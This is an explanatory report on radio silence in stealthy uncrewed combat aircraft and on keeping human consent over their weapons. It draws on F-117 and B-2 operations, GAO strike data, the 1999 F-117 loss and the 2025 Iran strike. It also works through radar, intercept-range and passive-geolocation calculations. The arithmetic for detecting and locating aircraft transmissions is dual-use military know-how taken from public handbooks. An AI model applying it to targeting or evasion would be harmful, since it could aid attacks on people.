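# Radio silence in stealthy uncrewed combat aircraft and human control over their weapons

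## Why a stealthy aircraft keeps quiet, and what changes when nobody is on board

An uncrewed combat aircraft is a reusable aircraft, with no one on board, that carries and releases weapons. The armed drones of the past two decades, such as the American MQ-9 Reaper, mostly flew where nobody could readily shoot them down. Their crews sat on the ground, watched live video over a satellite link and released the weapons themselves, which required the aircraft to transmit almost constantly. Some newer designs are meant to fly into airspace that an enemy defends, and they are stealthy, with shapes and materials that return little energy to a radar. Transmitting there can reveal the aircraft despite its stealth. It may therefore have to stay silent even when every link works, and this can cut off the person whose job is to approve the use of its weapons.

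The US Air Force is already flying collaborative combat aircraft (CCA), uncrewed combat aircraft meant to fly and fight alongside crewed fighters. Stassis (2026) reported in October, in *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*, that the pilot of an F-22 fighter gave high-level directives to a CCA in flight during one test. A pilot can give such directives only while a link to the CCA is open.

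### What an aircraft transmits

Crews talk by radio to controllers and to one another. A datalink carries similar traffic in digital form, such as positions, target tracks, images and orders. Radar sends out pulses and collects the echoes. An identification, friend or foe (IFF) transponder answers coded challenges from friendly forces so that they do not shoot at the aircraft, and some navigation equipment sends a signal to a ground beacon and times the reply. The laser that marks a target for a bomb is also a transmitter, and *JP 3-85*, the US military's joint doctrine for operations in the electromagnetic spectrum, groups it with air-to-air radar among the active sensors.

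Major Todd Swanhart, a US tanker tactics officer, said radios give an enemy the most useful emissions because voice traffic directly reveals what the mission is about. Murphy reported this view in *Silent flight makes 'boom' in refuel mission*, an account of a March 2013 exercise in which four tankers took fuel from four others without talking. Swanhart was ranking signals by their content, but a defender who only wants to locate the aircraft can use almost any of them. According to the Ukrainian outlet Espreso, the Czech VERA-NG receiver exploits emissions from radars, IFF transponders, navigation interrogators, communication equipment and jammers.

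Emissions control (EMCON) is the set of rules on when an aircraft may transmit by radio, radar or laser. *JP 3-85* also includes acoustic emitters in its definition, under which commanders should get the best command and control they can while limiting detection by the enemy and interference among friendly systems. In practice, EMCON works more like a dimmer than an on/off switch, a comparison the U.S. Naval Institute made in a June 2023 article on ships. The tanker crews of 2013 used four levels, according to an Air Force release reproduced on the website Battle Updates. Level I is open transmission. Level II restricts voice. Level III, which the crews flew, rules out radio communication but permits certain emitters, such as transponders and navigation aids. Level IV restricts all radio communication and emitter use.

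A flight that its crew would call radio-silent may still be transmitting. In the strict sense used here, self-imposed silence means choosing not to transmit, to avoid being detected or located. To judge whether a mission meets that definition, an assessor needs its emission plan, which schedules what the aircraft may send and receive in each phase.

### Detection by radar and detection by listening

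Stealth reduces an aircraft's radar signature, or radar cross-section: the size, in square metres, of an idealised reflector that would return the same echo. The reduction has to be enormous to be worth much. A radar pulse spreads out as it travels, so the power that reaches the aircraft falls with the square of the distance. The echo spreads out again on the way back and weakens by the same factor a second time. Its strength at the radar therefore falls with the fourth power of the distance, R. Setting the echo equal to the weakest signal that the radar can detect, and solving for distance, gives the formula that the US Air Force Academy (USAFA) sets its students in USAFA's *B-21 Threat Detection Range Analysis* (2026):

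R_max = [ P_t G_t G_r λ² σ / ((4π)³ S_min) ]^(1/4)

Here P_t is the radar's power, G_t and G_r are the gains of its transmitting and receiving antennas (how tightly they concentrate energy in one direction), λ is the wavelength and S_min is the weakest detectable echo. All of these belong to the radar. The aircraft's designer controls only the signature, σ, and it sits under a fourth root. For a generic radar that detects a 10-square-metre aircraft at 300 km, the formula gives:

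| Radar signature (m²) | Reduction | Detection range (km) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | none | 300 |
| 1 | 10-fold | 169 |
| 0.1 | 100-fold | 95 |
| 0.01 | 1,000-fold | 53 |
| 0.001 | 10,000-fold | 30 |

Cutting an aircraft's radar signature by a factor of 10,000 cuts its detection range by a factor of 10. Even the 30 km figure applies only to one radar and one viewing direction. RF Cafe's *Radar Cross Section*, a copy of a US Navy handbook chapter, gives an example bomber whose signature varies with viewing angle from slightly over 1 square metre to 100 square metres, enough to change the detection range by a factor of about three. The signature also depends on the radar's wavelength. Kostis (2025) points out in *The Future of Stealth Military Doctrine* that the B-2 bomber returns very little to radars at wavelengths of a few centimetres and a good deal more at metre wavelengths.

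If the aircraft transmits and the defender only listens, the signal makes the trip once. Its strength at the listener's antenna is P_t G_t G_r λ² / (4πR)², where P_t and G_t now describe the aircraft's own transmitter. It falls with the square of the distance instead of the fourth power, so a listener can double its range with a receiver four times as sensitive, while a radar would need a sixteenfold improvement. The signature σ does not appear in the expression, so reducing the aircraft's radar echo does not weaken the radio messages it sends.

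USAFA's *From Radar to EW* gives typical figures for the asymmetry. Air-defence radars detect an aircraft of the B-21 class at tens of kilometres. A receiver on the bomber could in theory detect those radars at thousands of kilometres, but in practice the curve of the Earth limits the range to a few hundred. The same geometry applies when the defender listens for the bomber's radio, but an aircraft's radio is usually far weaker than an air-defence radar, so the figure of thousands of kilometres does not apply. Whether a particular message would reach a particular listener requires a separate calculation.

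Past experience suggests that the horizon is a realistic limit for detecting strong signals with a passive receiver, which finds aircraft by their transmissions and transmits nothing itself. During the 1980s the Soviet Union used a Czech passive receiver called Ramona. According to Emmett's *Silent Trackers*, it tracked aircraft out to the radio horizon at about 450 km, well beyond the reach of most radars. The Czech Armed Forces' *Capabilities of VERA PSS* gives the same range for a later system, for signals between 1 and 18 GHz, with a location accuracy of 50 to 300 metres. Such systems compare when one signal arrives at several separate stations, a method that the manufacturer OMNIPOL's *VERA-NG* calls time difference of arrival. These figures come from people with reason to think well of the equipment, since Emmett drew on the engineers who built Ramona and the other sources are the user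 and the manufacturer. Ramona also tracked aircraft by their radars, which emit strong signals. But the horizon for an aircraft 12 km up is about 450 km away, so the claimed range is plausible.

A radar that detects the aircraft at 30 km covers about 2,800 square kilometres, and a listener that can hear it at 450 km covers 225 times as much. A stealthy aircraft therefore gives away more by transmitting than an ordinary one, which radar may already detect at 300 km. Its designers have accepted higher costs, a smaller payload and tighter design limits to make it hard to detect by radar, and one careless signal may reveal where to look. Silence cannot hide it from a heat sensor or from a radar that is close enough, but it does leave a passive receiver with no signal to detect. USAFA's *Electromagnetic Support* lists emissions control among the conditions in which such a receiver detects nothing.

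### Three flows of information

"The link" to an uncrewed aircraft is shorthand for three flows of information, and silence does not affect them equally.

A satellite, a ground station or another aircraft transmits commands to the uncrewed aircraft, such as a new route, a recall, or a yes or no on a target. The uncrewed aircraft needs only a working receiver, and it can listen indefinitely without revealing itself. An aircraft that is listening but not transmitting is receive-only.

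The aircraft transmits its position, fuel, faults, remaining weapons and, above all, what its sensors show of the target. Images require a longer or faster transmission than a short status code. Under strict radio silence, the aircraft sends none of this information.

Aircraft in a formation also send each other messages to divide up targets and avoid collisions. They take turns sending and receiving, and a single aircraft that stays silent can still receive what the others send. If one of the others has a pilot on board, that pilot may also send commands this way.

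Control over a weapon normally uses the first two flows together. Release consent is a human's approval for a particular weapon to be used on a particular target. A person needs recent information about the target to decide sensibly, and the decision then has to reach the aircraft. A receive-only aircraft can receive the decision but cannot send information about the target, such as images from its own cameras. Its controller can still forbid the attack, perhaps because a satellite or another aircraft has seen something. The emission plan specifies which messages are worth exempting from silence.

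Jamming is an enemy transmission that drowns out the signals a receiver needs, so the link fails even if the aircraft's own side wants to use it. Under self-imposed silence, the link still works, but that side chooses not to use it because transmitting might reveal the aircraft.

### The same silence with and without a crew

When a crewed bomber turns off all its transmitters, the two people on board cannot tell headquarters what they see, but they can still decide at the target not to release the weapon. If the sensor picture shows that a bus has stopped on the bridge, or that the building does not match the photograph in their folder, they can bring the bomb home.

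With nobody on board, radio silence separates the aircraft from everyone. The last look, the latest moment at which a human saw information about the target, may have come before the aircraft went quiet, perhaps hours earlier. Unless another source is watching and can send a recall, nobody will know about the bus.

Silent military operations rely heavily on advance planning and on the people present. The tanker crews in Murphy's account could need a week or more to prepare for some silent missions, compared with a day for normal ones. One of their pilots found silent flights easier than ordinary ones because everybody had worked through the hard parts beforehand, but said that last-minute contingencies call for an experienced crew. The U.S. Naval Institute's recommendations for silent ships include mission command, under which the commanding officer at the scene acts without first asking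 permission. An uncrewed aircraft can benefit from the same planning, but it has no officer at the scene to make such decisions.

The lack of a crew does not by itself call for silence either. The naval article proposes that an uncrewed ship transmit as a radar picket while the crewed ships near it stay silent. An owner who can accept losing a machine may prefer that it do the transmitting. The difficulty arises with aircraft that are valuable, stealthy and deep inside someone else's defences.

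Emmett argued that a platform that emits nothing is unlikely to be useful, because modern warfare depends so heavily on digital links. Kostis offers autonomy as a solution, since machines following a programmed mission can coordinate their manoeuvres without sending signals, and adds that the need for human intervention "can be a vulnerability". The point about radio is fair, because an aircraft that does not have to ask a human for decisions has less to transmit. However, Kostis cites no trial to support it, and the argument is about moving undetected. Who should approve the use of a weapon is a separate question, and the word "autonomy" is too broad to describe it.

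### Flying, finding targets and releasing weapons

An aircraft flies autonomously when software steers it, keeps it in formation, avoids obstacles and brings it home, within a task that people have set. This technology is well advanced. In November 2026, CCAs running Shield AI's Hivemind software flew in formation and carried out tactics for air combat beyond visual range, according to *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026). Manoeuvring into a position to shoot still counts as autonomous flight under this definition.

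Finding targets autonomously means that software picks an object out of the sensor data and labels it as something to attack. Radar warning receivers do a limited form of this labelling. According to USAFA, the receiver sorts incoming pulses by frequency, direction and width, measures the interval between them, and compares the result with a library of stored descriptions to identify the type of radar. Even a very close match contains no information about what is near the radar, such as a clinic.

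An aircraft releases weapons autonomously when software commits a weapon to a target that no human has approved for that weapon, regardless of who or what operates the release mechanism. If a commander approves a strike on a particular bunker before take-off, and the aircraft silently drops the bomb there four hours later, a human chose the target. This is pre-authorisation, which means that release consent is given, with conditions attached, before the silent phase begins. If the order is to attack any missile launcher found inside a fifty-kilometre square, people have approved a category and an area, and software selects the target. Someone listening with a passive receiver could not tell the two missions apart.

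Radio silence makes some kinds of autonomy more necessary than others. A silent aircraft with no crew must fly itself, at least between any commands it receives. It must find its own target only if the target can move or planners could not determine its position. It is never physically necessary for the aircraft to release a weapon without human consent, because it can always return with the weapon or transmit and risk detection. Whether the military disadvantages of those options could justify release without consent is a question of law and policy.

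### What a reviewer has to settle

For a particular aircraft and mission, the questions come in roughly this order:

1. What do the crews of silent stealth aircraft such as the F-117 and B-2 do for themselves, and who or what does it when there is no crew?
2. Would a given transmission be heard, and would the listener get a position good enough to act on?
3. Could a datalink that is harder to detect remove the need for silence, or only shorten it?
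4. What must the aircraft send, and what can it manage by only receiving?
5. Which human judgements went into the plan before take-off, and what happens when the facts change?
6. When should the aircraft break silence to ask for release consent?
7. Which of these abilities have test aircraft (the American X-45 and X-47B, the British Taranis, the European nEUROn) demonstrated, and under what conditions?
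8. If the human is in a crewed aircraft nearby, does that person have the information, the time and the link to refuse?
9. How much does anyone outside China and Russia know about control over the GJ-11 and the S-70, their stealthy uncrewed aircraft?
10. If silence was a choice, can it justify letting the aircraft decide?

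## How crews of the F-117 and B-2 work in radio silence

The crews of the F-117 and B-2 learned to fly the dangerous part of a mission with little or no radio, a practice that designers of uncrewed combat aircraft have inherited. The F-117 was a single-seat attack aircraft that the US Air Force kept secret until 1988 and flew against Iraq in early 1991. The B-2, a bomber with a crew of two, first went to war in 1999. An uncrewed aircraft, or somebody far away from it, has to take over the jobs these crews did on board.

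### One sortie over Iraq

Retired Lieutenant Colonel Dale Zelko flew the F-117 on 20 combat missions in the 1991 Gulf War from Khamis Mushait, a mountain air base in south-western Saudi Arabia. In his account, preparation for silence began before he reached the aircraft. The F-117 had no satellite navigation at the time and relied on an inertial system, which works out position by measuring the aircraft's movements from a known starting point, without sending or receiving signals. Aligning the system took 43 minutes, during which the aircraft had to stay still. If it failed in flight, the pilot could not restart it and had to head for the nearest airstrip.

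The F-117s took off in pairs, 20 seconds apart. Ground crews had removed the red rotating beacon and covered the spot with radar-absorbing material, which left only wingtip lights that another F-117 pilot could barely see. Pilots avoided each other by timing and altitude. Carrying two 2,000-pound bombs from a runway 6,700 feet above sea level, the aircraft could not take off with a full load of fuel, so each pair had to meet a tanker about 25 minutes later. The pilots found the tanker by the schedule and flew up to it without using the radio ("comm out"). Once the tanker's refuelling boom was connected, the pilot and boom operator could talk over an intercom that ran through it.

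The aircraft flew north with the tankers to a point near the border. Each pilot topped up just before his "push time", when the plan allowed him to cross, and then went on alone. Pilots would "stealth up" before crossing. Zelko does not list the steps, but HistoryNet reports that the F-117's radio antennas retracted beneath its skin when not in use, and that it carried no radar because even an inactive set reflects energy. The pilots did not talk on the radio or "squawk" (answer IFF challenges) after they crossed the border.

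Air & Space Forces Magazine's *A Strike by Stealth* (1992) follows another pilot, Major Gregory Feest, who dropped the first bomb of the war. His radios were on but silent, so the aircraft was receive-only in the sense used here. At the border he checked that every outside light was off and compared his remaining fuel with a figure planners had calculated beforehand. The lights mattered as much as the radio. *Stealth* (Kacena, 1995) explains that one neglected signature can defeat the purpose of reducing the others, and gives the example of a stealthy aircraft flying at night with its lights on.

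F-117 pilots relied on precise timing instead of radio calls, and had practised hitting a target within one second of the planned moment. The first bombs were due on Baghdad at 3:00 a.m., and planners gave the first Tomahawk cruise missile a window from 3:06 to 3:11. On the way out, Zelko met another F-117, usually not the one he had set out with, at an exact second and place, with an altitude difference fixed in advance. The two then looked for a tanker together, often with only minutes of fuel left to find it and sometimes in storms.

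The sorties lasted about five and a half hours, including 60 to 70 minutes inside Iraq. Strict silence therefore lasted roughly an hour, with a tanker and friendly airspace before and after. These sorties did not test the much longer silence that designers may want from an uncrewed aircraft.

### What the pilot could still decide

Feest's target was a bunker at Nukhayb, about 150 miles inside Iraq, that linked the border radars to air-defence headquarters in Baghdad. Before take-off, he had entered the coordinates of the target and every checkpoint, and the autopilot flew the turns. Onboard sensors showed him where radars were searching, and he steered around them.

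Near the target, the computer put cross hairs where the bunker should be on an infrared picture much like black-and-white television. Feest compared the picture with an aerial photograph strapped to his leg until he could make out the bunker and some of its support structures. He moved the cross hairs to the centre of the roof and pressed a button that fixed the aim point and switched on a laser for the bomb to follow. The display showed when the bomb could reach the target. He checked his position, decided the computer was right, and pressed the release. Major Robert Eskridge, describing a typical attack for the same article, said the pilot then kept the cross hairs on the aim point while the bomb fell.

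An F-117 kept radio silence while bombing, but it was not silent in the strict sense because its laser was on. Its pilot was still watching the target when the bomb hit.

Commanders had chosen the target, and the pilot had no authority to look for another. He could keep the bomb if he failed to find the target, doubted what he saw, or judged that the weather ruled out an attack. He could also go to an alternate if the plan contained one. Neither choice required a radio call. *Nighthawks Over Iraq* (Myers, 1996), a chronology of the F-117 wing's war reproduced in the Pentagon's GulfLINK archive (1996), records that on one night in late January bad weather prevented an attack on the airfield at Qayyarah West, and the wing attacked the alternate target at Al Asad instead.

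A pilot at the release point catches some errors and misses others. Comparing a building with its photograph confirms that it is the building pictured, but not that somebody chose the right photograph. During the American invasion of Panama in December 1989, a last-minute change caused confusion over which aircraft was to bomb what. HistoryNet reports that one F-117 put its bomb in a field beside a barracks, as intended, to stun the soldiers inside. The second pilot also hit his aim point, but it was the wrong one. The crews that bombed a shelter in Baghdad in 1991 and the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 likewise struck the points that planners had given them.

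### How often the bombs came home

Early claims about the F-117 obscure how often a silent plan met conditions in which the pilot could not drop. *Gulf War Workhorses Suffer in Analysis* (Los Angeles Times, 1992) reported that senior Air Force officers put the aircraft's success rate at 90 percent after the Gulf War, but that a later classified analysis found bombs on the primary target in about 60 percent of missions. The Defense Department told Congress that 1,634 of the 2,040 bombs dropped had hit, a rate of 80 percent.

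The U.S. Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993), a large study that the service commissioned from civilian and military analysts, also puts the figure at 80 percent. Its tables of daily F-117 attacks count a "strike" only when an aircraft released a weapon. A pilot who flew to the target, saw only cloud and went home is therefore left out of that count, and out of any rate based on bombs dropped.

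The General Accounting Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress, counted him. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1997) used the wing's own database and started from the attacks that commanders had ordered, with one aircraft sent against one aim point counting as one strike:

| Outcome of F-117 strikes, 1991 | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered | 2,271 | 100% |
| No bomb dropped: weather | 412 | 18.1% |
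| No bomb dropped: aborted in the air | 140 | 6.2% |
| No bomb dropped: aborted on the ground | 17 | 0.8% |
| No bomb dropped: total | 569 | 25.1% |
| Bomb dropped | 1,702 | 74.9% |

On one in four planned strikes, the pilot dropped no bomb. None of these failures resulted from enemy fire or efforts to evade it. On the first night, which was the most thoroughly planned, pilots held back 13 of the 60 bombs they were due to drop. The wing's chronology records a similar result for a wave of eight aircraft on 26 January, with eight hits, three misses and five bombs held back because of weather.

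Not all of the 569 aborts were human refusals to attack. Some were mechanical failures, and GAO does not separate cases in which the pilot studied his display and held back from those in which the flight turned round earlier. But when bad weather stopped an attack, it was mostly because the pilot could not find or identify the target or because the laser could not reach it, and somebody had to recognise this. An uncrewed aircraft would need a rule for each such case. It would use these rules often, and might well use them more often in places cloudier than Baghdad. GAO noted that cloud at or below 3,000 feet has historically covered Baghdad 9 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for Osan in South Korea and 64 percent for St Petersburg.

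Many of the hits counted in the 80 percent figure are also doubtful. GAO found that 535 of the 1,677 hits in the wing's database, about a third, either had no usable video or conflicted with other entries. In 96 cases there was no video at all, and the wing relied on the pilot's word. Another 360 were listed as hits despite a recorded miss distance, in one case 164.5 metres. In training, the wing had treated a bomb more than 3 feet from the aim point as a gross error and a drop without video as a miss. When the war began, it started counting a bomb as a hit if it had probably hurt the enemy, even if it struck a neighbouring bunker.

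Excluding all 535 lowers the hit rate to about 55 percent, which GAO offered as a worst case. The true rate is probably well above that, because half of the recorded miss distances for hits were under 5 metres, and a 2,000-pound bomb that lands 5 metres from a radar will usually still destroy it. Whether a 5-metre miss is legally acceptable depends on what is beside the radar.

| Measure | Rate |
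|---|---|
| Hits among bombs dropped, all claims accepted | 80% |
| Hits among bombs dropped, all doubtful claims rejected | about 55% |
| Planned strikes in which a bomb was dropped | 75% |
| Chance that a planned strike ended in a hit | 41–60% |

The last row is the product of the others (0.75 × 0.55 and 0.75 × 0.80). GAO's covering letter confusingly calls it the "bomb hit rate", but the body of the evaluation shows that it is not. A low figure in that row can result from poor aim or from pilots sensibly bringing their bombs home.

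The Air Force's supporters disliked the findings. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO Launches a Dud* criticized GAO's 1996 summary for leaving the impression that stealthy aircraft did no better than older and cheaper ones. The Survey's summary, as PBS Frontline quotes it, supports the magazine on the aircraft's value, crediting the F-117 with 2 percent of the attack sorties and nearly 40 percent of the strategic targets struck. But this argument about the F-117's value does not change the count of undropped bombs.

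### The F-117 lost over Serbia

No F-117 was lost in 1991. On 27 March 1999, the fourth night of NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, a missile battery shot one down west of Belgrade with the S-125, a Soviet design from around 1960. The pilot, Zelko, ejected, and an American rescue team reached him within hours. The aircraft's wreckage is on display in Belgrade.

The rest of the account depends largely on the battery's commander, Zoltán Dani, who has given many interviews. NATO aircraft carried missiles that home on radar transmissions, so by his account he let the guidance radar transmit for only about 20 seconds at a time and kept the battery moving. He says his crew found the F-117 by radar, not by listening for its radio, using a search radar that worked at metre wavelengths, against which stealth is less effective. Three other claims are harder to confirm: that his men had modified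 that radar, that the aircraft's bomb-bay doors were open at the critical moment, and that watchers near the Italian base had reported the take-off.

Another explanation for the loss of Zelko's F-117 is that F-117s had flown similar routes on previous nights. This would matter for silent operations because pilots who cannot talk depend on routes and times set beforehand, and an enemy who sees them repeated can prepare. Radio silence did not protect Zelko from a battery that was already close to his path and needed its radar for only a few seconds.

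### New targets for B-2 crews in flight

The B-2 entered combat in the same campaign, flying from Missouri to Yugoslavia and back in about 30 hours. Because the plan could go out of date before the aircraft arrived, B-2 crews from 1999 on could receive new targets over satellite radio on the way. They entered the new coordinates into their satellite-guided bombs. As with a recall, a crew could receive such a message without breaking radio silence but would have to transmit to confirm it.

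A late change can go wrong, as it did in Panama. A B-2 crew can handle one better than an F-117 pilot could, because it has hours of transit to work through the change and a second person to check the figures. An uncrewed aircraft does not automatically have either advantage. Its software can load new coordinates instantly, but there is nobody aboard who might ask why the target has moved.

Satellite-guided bombs also changed the pilot's role because they work through cloud, the largest cause of undropped bombs in GAO's table. The pilot no longer needs to match the target to a photograph, as Feest did with a bunker. The crew still decides whether to release, but can now do so without seeing the target. The B-2's radar can produce an image of the ground, but only by transmitting. Knowing that a human released the weapon therefore assures a reviewer less than it did in 1991, unless somebody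 can say what the human was looking at.

### The strike on Iran in June 2025

Seven B-2s left Missouri around midnight on a Friday in June 2025 and flew east for 18 hours to bomb Iranian nuclear sites at Fordow and Natanz. General Dan Caine, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, said they travelled with "minimal communications" (Olay, *Hegseth, Caine Laud Success of U.S. Strike on Iran Nuke Sites*). Other B-2s flew west over the Pacific as decoys.

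According to Caine, quoted in TWZ's *B-2 Strikes On Iran*, each bomber had a crew of two. The bombers refuelled several times and, once over land, joined their escorts in a narrow piece of airspace at exact times, again with minimal communications. The rendezvous was like Zelko's but on a far larger scale. Breaking Defense's *Operation Midnight Hammer* (2025) reports that more than 125 American aircraft took part. Fighters flew ahead of the bombers and fired at possible missile sites before anyone there could shoot. The lead B-2 released two 30,000-pound bombs at Fordow at about 2:10 a.m. local time. The bombers dropped 14 in all on two sites, a submarine fired cruise missiles at a third, and the strikes on all three were over in 25 minutes. Caine said that Iran's fighters had not flown and that its missile systems appeared not to have detected the aircraft.

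The crews broke radio silence on the way home. Radio enthusiasts heard them call air traffic control on an open frequency near the Strait of Gibraltar and give their destination. TWZ published later recordings in which the crews discuss parking spaces and brushing their teeth. Emissions control varied by phase of the mission, as in 1991, but the silent phase lasted most of a day rather than about an hour.

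"Minimal" communication still allows some messages, and Caine did not say which ones the crews sent or received. His account therefore does not prove that bombers can work for 18 hours with no link. Silence was also only one of several factors that helped the bombers escape. Israel had been attacking Iranian air defences for days, and TWZ cites a report by the news site Axios that Washington had given Israel a list of the defences it wanted eliminated. Decoys, escorts and stealth also helped, and nobody outside the operation can tell how much each factor contributed.

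Radio silence was also easier because the targets were fixed. Fordow could not move, and the bunker Feest attacked was where his photograph showed it. Planners could settle nearly everything in advance because so little about the targets would change. They had months to prepare for the 1991 strikes and many years for the 2025 strike. The pilots on board could decide whatever the planners could not settle.

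## Working out whether a transmission would be heard and located

An order to stay silent is based on the predictions that a defender's receiver would detect the transmission and that the defender could then locate the aircraft. A reviewer can check both predictions by asking for a few inputs and doing some simple algebra. The examples below use generic values and do not describe any particular aircraft or defence.

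### How far away a receiver can hear

The intercept range is the greatest distance at which a given listener can detect a given transmission. To find it, set the strength of the arriving signal equal to the weakest signal the receiver can detect, S_min, and solve for distance. Naval Air Warfare Center Weapons Division's *Electronic Warfare and Radar Systems Engineering Handbook* (2012), a US Navy reference for engineers, gives the result in this form:

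R_max = (λ / 4π) × √(P_t G_t G_r / S_min)

The aircraft's operators know its transmitter power (P_t), antenna gain (G_t) and wavelength (λ). They have to estimate the listener's antenna gain (G_r) and the weakest signal the listener can detect (S_min), so the accuracy of the result depends on the quality of their intelligence about the listener.

Noise determines S_min. The random motion of electrons in any warm conductor produces about 4 × 10⁻²¹ watts of noise per hertz of bandwidth at room temperature. Bandwidth is the width of the range of frequencies the receiver admits, so a wider bandwidth lets in more noise. The receiver's own electronics multiply this noise by a factor called the noise figure. The signal must then exceed the total noise by some margin, the detection threshold, or the receiver will repeatedly register noise as signals.

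Engineers write these ratios in decibels (dB), which turn multiplication into addition: 3 dB is a doubling, 10 dB a factor of 10 and 20 dB a factor of 100. Power in dBm is power relative to one milliwatt. Suppose an aircraft transmits 10 watts at 1 GHz, equally in all directions:

| Item | Value |
|---|---|
| Transmitter power (10 W) | 40 dBm |
| Aircraft's antenna gain | 0 dB |
| Listener's antenna gain | 20 dB |
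| Thermal noise in a 5 MHz bandwidth | −107 dBm |
| Receiver's noise figure | 5 dB |
| Detection threshold | 13 dB |
| Weakest detectable signal (−107 + 5 + 13) | −89 dBm |
| Loss the signal can suffer on the way (40 + 0 + 20 + 89) | 149 dB |

In free space the loss in decibels is 92.45 + 20 log(f × R), with the frequency f in gigahertz and the distance R in kilometres. At 1 GHz, a loss of 149 dB corresponds to about 670 km. The signal received at that distance has a power of little more than a trillionth of a watt.

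The threshold of 13 dB, or 20 times the noise, is a common textbook choice. A receiver set to it detects a steady signal roughly nine times in ten and registers noise as a signal about once in a million looks. With a bandwidth of 5 MHz, it takes about five million looks a second, so it raises several false alarms every second. Its operators therefore need repeated detections, or a pattern they recognise, before they can treat a detection as evidence of a transmission.

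The Earth usually blocks the signal before 670 km. Radio waves at these frequencies travel in nearly straight lines, although the atmosphere bends them slightly downward. The usual approximation for the radio horizon, in kilometres, is 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂), where h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the aircraft and of the listener's antenna in metres. For an aircraft at 10 km and an antenna 10 metres above flat ground, the horizon is about 425 km away, which is less than 670 km and therefore sets the limit.

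It does so by a thin margin. At 425 km the signal is only 4 dB, or two and a half times, stronger than the listener needs. The handbook warns that its equation leaves out absorption in the atmosphere and any mismatch between the orientation of the two antennas, and those losses could use up much of the 4 dB. Changing one input at a time has larger effects:

| Case | Free-space range (km) | Horizon (km) | Intercept range (km) |
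|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 670 | 425 | 425 |
| Transmitter power of 1 W | 213 | 425 | 213 |
| Transmitter power of 0.1 W | 67 | 425 | 67 |
| Listener's antenna has no gain | 67 | 425 | 67 |
| Listener's bandwidth of 500 MHz | 67 | 425 | 67 |
| Aircraft at 300 m | 670 | 84 | 84 |
| Listener in an aircraft at 10 km | 670 | 824 | 670 |

Flying at 300 metres shortens the range at which listeners on the ground can intercept a transmission as much as cutting its power by a factor of about 64. The horizon hardly limits interception by another aircraft, so the range there depends on the strength of the signal.

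A more sensitive listener generally covers fewer directions or frequencies at once. An antenna with 20 dB of gain covers about a hundredth of all directions, such as a fan four degrees high and a hundred degrees wide, so it must already be facing the transmitter. In the handbook's comparison of receiver types, a narrow-band receiver detects signals down to −90 dBm, almost exactly the baseline, but needs about a second to tune across an octave (a doubling of frequency) and may miss a short message on another channel. The simplest wide-open receivers monitor their whole band at once, but without an amplifier they need signals of −40 to −50 dBm. A receiver that needs −40 dBm would not detect the baseline signal beyond about 2.4 km.

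The example resembles Link 16, the datalink that most NATO combat aircraft share, in its frequency and in transmitting in all directions. ADBR's *Advanced Data Links*, an Australian defence article from 2020, warns that listeners can detect Link 16 transmissions and potentially locate the senders, and that hopping between frequencies gives limited protection against advanced receivers. A directional link would need a separate calculation, because G_t would then depend on the listener's position.

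Even an aircraft that is only receiving emits a little, because many receivers contain an oscillator whose signal can leak out through the antenna. The handbook gives a US military limit for such emissions under EMCON of −110 dBm per square metre at one nautical mile. That corresponds to about 0.4 microwatts at the antenna, about 23 million times less than the 10 watts in the example, and the baseline listener would have to come within about 140 metres to detect it. A reviewer can reasonably treat a receive-only aircraft as silent, provided somebody has measured the leakage with every system set as it will be on the mission.

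A receiver beyond the horizon can sometimes pick up a transmission, because the lower atmosphere scatters a small part of a radio signal over the horizon. The Czech company ERA sells a receiver, PLESS, that uses this effect. According to Janes, ERA claims a bearing error below half a degree for such signals. PLESS is meant for slow-moving and stationary targets, such as ground-based radars. Scattering weakens a signal enormously, so an aircraft's 10-watt radio is a much less promising target than a radar.

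### Turning a detection into a position

A defender who detects a transmission knows only that something is out there. Estimating the transmitter's position, known as getting a fix, takes more equipment, and the fix's margin of error depends on the method and on where the receivers are.

The oldest way to locate a transmitter is to cross bearings. A direction finder measures the direction a signal comes from, which gives a line on the map. A second direction finder elsewhere gives another line, and the transmitter is near the point where the two cross. At 200 km, a bearing that is wrong by one degree misses the transmitter by 3.5 km. According to the Naval Air Warfare Center Weapons Division, receivers that compare signal strength between several antennas typically err by 3 to 10 degrees, and those that compare phase (the position within the wave's cycle) by 0.1 to 3 degrees. Across both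 types, that is a miss of 350 metres to 35 km at 200 km.

The aircraft's distance is less certain than its sideways position. Bearings from two direction finders 50 km apart to an aircraft 200 km away cross at only about 14 degrees, so a small error in either bearing moves the crossing point much nearer or farther. If each bearing is uncertain by one degree, the distance is uncertain by about 20 km.

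Ramona and VERA use time difference of arrival instead. The difference in a signal's arrival time at two stations places the transmitter on a hyperbola, and two such curves from three stations cross at its position. The stations need accurately synchronised clocks, but the calculation does not require the time of transmission.

In a hypothetical case, three stations stand 25 km apart in a straight line, and an aircraft is 200 km away, opposite the middle station. Each arrival time is uncertain by 20 nanoseconds, during which radio waves travel 6 metres.

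- Sideways: moving the aircraft one metre to the side changes the difference between its distances to the two outer stations by about 25 cm. The two timing errors combine to about 8.5 metres, so the sideways error is about 34 metres.
- Depth: moving the aircraft one metre farther away lengthens all three paths almost equally. Only the slight curvature of the arriving wave changes, which the stations measure by adding up how much later it reaches the two outer stations than the middle one. That sum changes by about 1.5 cm. The timing errors in it combine to about 15 metres, so the depth error is about 950 metres.

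The fix is therefore a long, thin sliver pointing at the stations. Sideways error grows in proportion to distance and depth error with its square:

| Distance (km) | Timing, sideways | Timing, depth | One 1° bearing, sideways | Two crossed 1° bearings, depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17 m | 250 m | 1.7 km | 5 km |
| 200 | 34 m | 950 m | 3.5 km | 20 km |
| 400 | 68 m | 3.8 km | 7 km | 80 km |

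Makers tend to quote the more favourable accuracy figures. In *PET sensor VERA-NG as a part of GBAD*, a presentation from ERA at an electronic warfare conference, Stejskal (2019) calculates the location error for a target 100 km away, assuming a timing error of 10 nanoseconds and a 15 km baseline. The error is 20 metres sideways and 200 metres in height, which is harder to measure because the stations differ little in elevation. The arithmetic is right, but the example leaves out the depth error, which would be roughly a kilometre for three stations spread along that 15 km line. The Czech Armed Forces' accuracy figure of 50 to 300 metres is believable at moderate distances or with widely spread stations, but hard to reconcile with a compact line of stations and a target near the horizon.

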